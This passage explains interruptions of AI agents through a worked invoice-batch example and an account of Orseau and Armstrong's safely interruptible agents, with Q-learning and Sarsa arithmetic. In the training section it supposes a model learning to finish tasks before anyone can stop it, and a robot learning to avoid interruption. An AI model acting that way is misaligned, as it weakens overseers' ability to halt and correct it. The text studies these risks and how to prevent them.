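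The employee presses stop and writes, "Stop, use the new rate of 10%." This allows at least three errors:

- **Omission.** The agent sees the finished draft of invoice 7, assumes that it has sent it and continues with invoice 8. The seventh customer never receives a bill.
- **Repetition.** The agent applies the correction to the whole batch and sends the first six invoices again. Six customers now have one invoice for £1,200 and another for £1,100, and some may pay both.
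- **Stale action.** The agent correctly works out that invoice 7 is next, but sends the saved draft for £1,200. It uses the new rate only from invoice 8.

The company has also overcharged the first six customers by £600 in total, and the agent cannot tell from the message whether to issue corrections or leave that to someone else.

Before writing a better message, the employee checks the mail service and records the state of the batch:

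| Invoices | Status at the mail service | Tax rate used | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Sent | 20% | Accounts team to issue corrections |
| 7 | Not sent, draft saved | 20% | Delete draft, prepare again and send |
| 8–10 | Not sent | None yet | Prepare and send |

She could then write:

> The tax rate for this batch is 10%. Invoices 1 to 6 have been sent. Do not resend or change them, because the accounts team will correct them. Delete the draft of invoice 7 and prepare a new one. Then prepare invoices 8 to 10. Show me all four before you send anything. After I approve them, send each one once.

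The mail service's status for invoice 7 and the instruction to prepare it again prevent the omission. The entry for invoices 1 to 6 and the instruction not to resend them prevent the repetition, and the harness can enforce that instruction by blocking those customers' addresses. Deleting the draft, which contains the old total, prevents the stale action. The message to the agent omits the old rate, which is in the record only because the accounts team needs it.

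The employee asks to see all four invoices to check that the agent has applied the correction. Each should show £100 of tax and a total of £1,100. After approving them, she watches the agent send invoice 7, the riskiest because it had an old draft. She checks that the mail service has exactly one message to that customer, with the right total, and then lets the agent send the other three. An idempotency key on each send request would guard against duplicates caused by the network.

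If the company also wanted the agent to correct the first six invoices, that would be a separate task with its own list and approval. Each part of this procedure draws on evidence or arguments described above, but nobody has tested the whole procedure against the bare message.

### Interruptions and training

An interruption could also affect a system's future behavior if the system learns from it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards which actions to prefer. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or get a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot outdoors and brings it back in. The robot may learn to expect less reward from going out and begin to stay inside even in dry weather.

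They call a system safely interruptible if interruptions do not change the behaviour it eventually learns. Whether they do can depend on a detail of the learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action from its immediate reward, r, plus the discounted value of what can happen next:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

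Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose going outside earns no immediate reward, carrying a box in is worth 10, an enforced return without a box is worth 2, and γ is 0.9. After an interruption, Q-learning still values going outside at 0.9 × 10, or 9, because carrying a box in remains the best next action. Sarsa values it at 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, because the actual next action was the enforced return.

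Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a modified version of Sarsa can be too, if interruptions leave the system enough opportunity to explore. The result concerns what a system learns and does not ensure that the system will obey a stop command or resume at the right step.

It also does not apply directly to the invoice agent, whose model does not learn while it works. Stopping the agent can affect its later behavior only if the developer uses the session for training. If a developer trained a model on many such sessions and scored every stopped run as a failure, the model might learn to finish before anyone could stop it. Leaving out the stopped runs, or scoring them by how well the agent followed the correction, would reduce that incentive.

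Training might also make agents better at resuming, as Salimi and colleagues suggested for voice models. Wink, MemoSync, PAUSE and RETIRE change the software around a model, not its parameters. The main tests of interrupted coding and web agents measured existing models without training them to resume, and it is unknown whether AI companies train models this way privately. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on interrupted tasks and another on the same tasks without interruptions, then compare how many steps each skipped, repeated or carried out under an outdated instruction.
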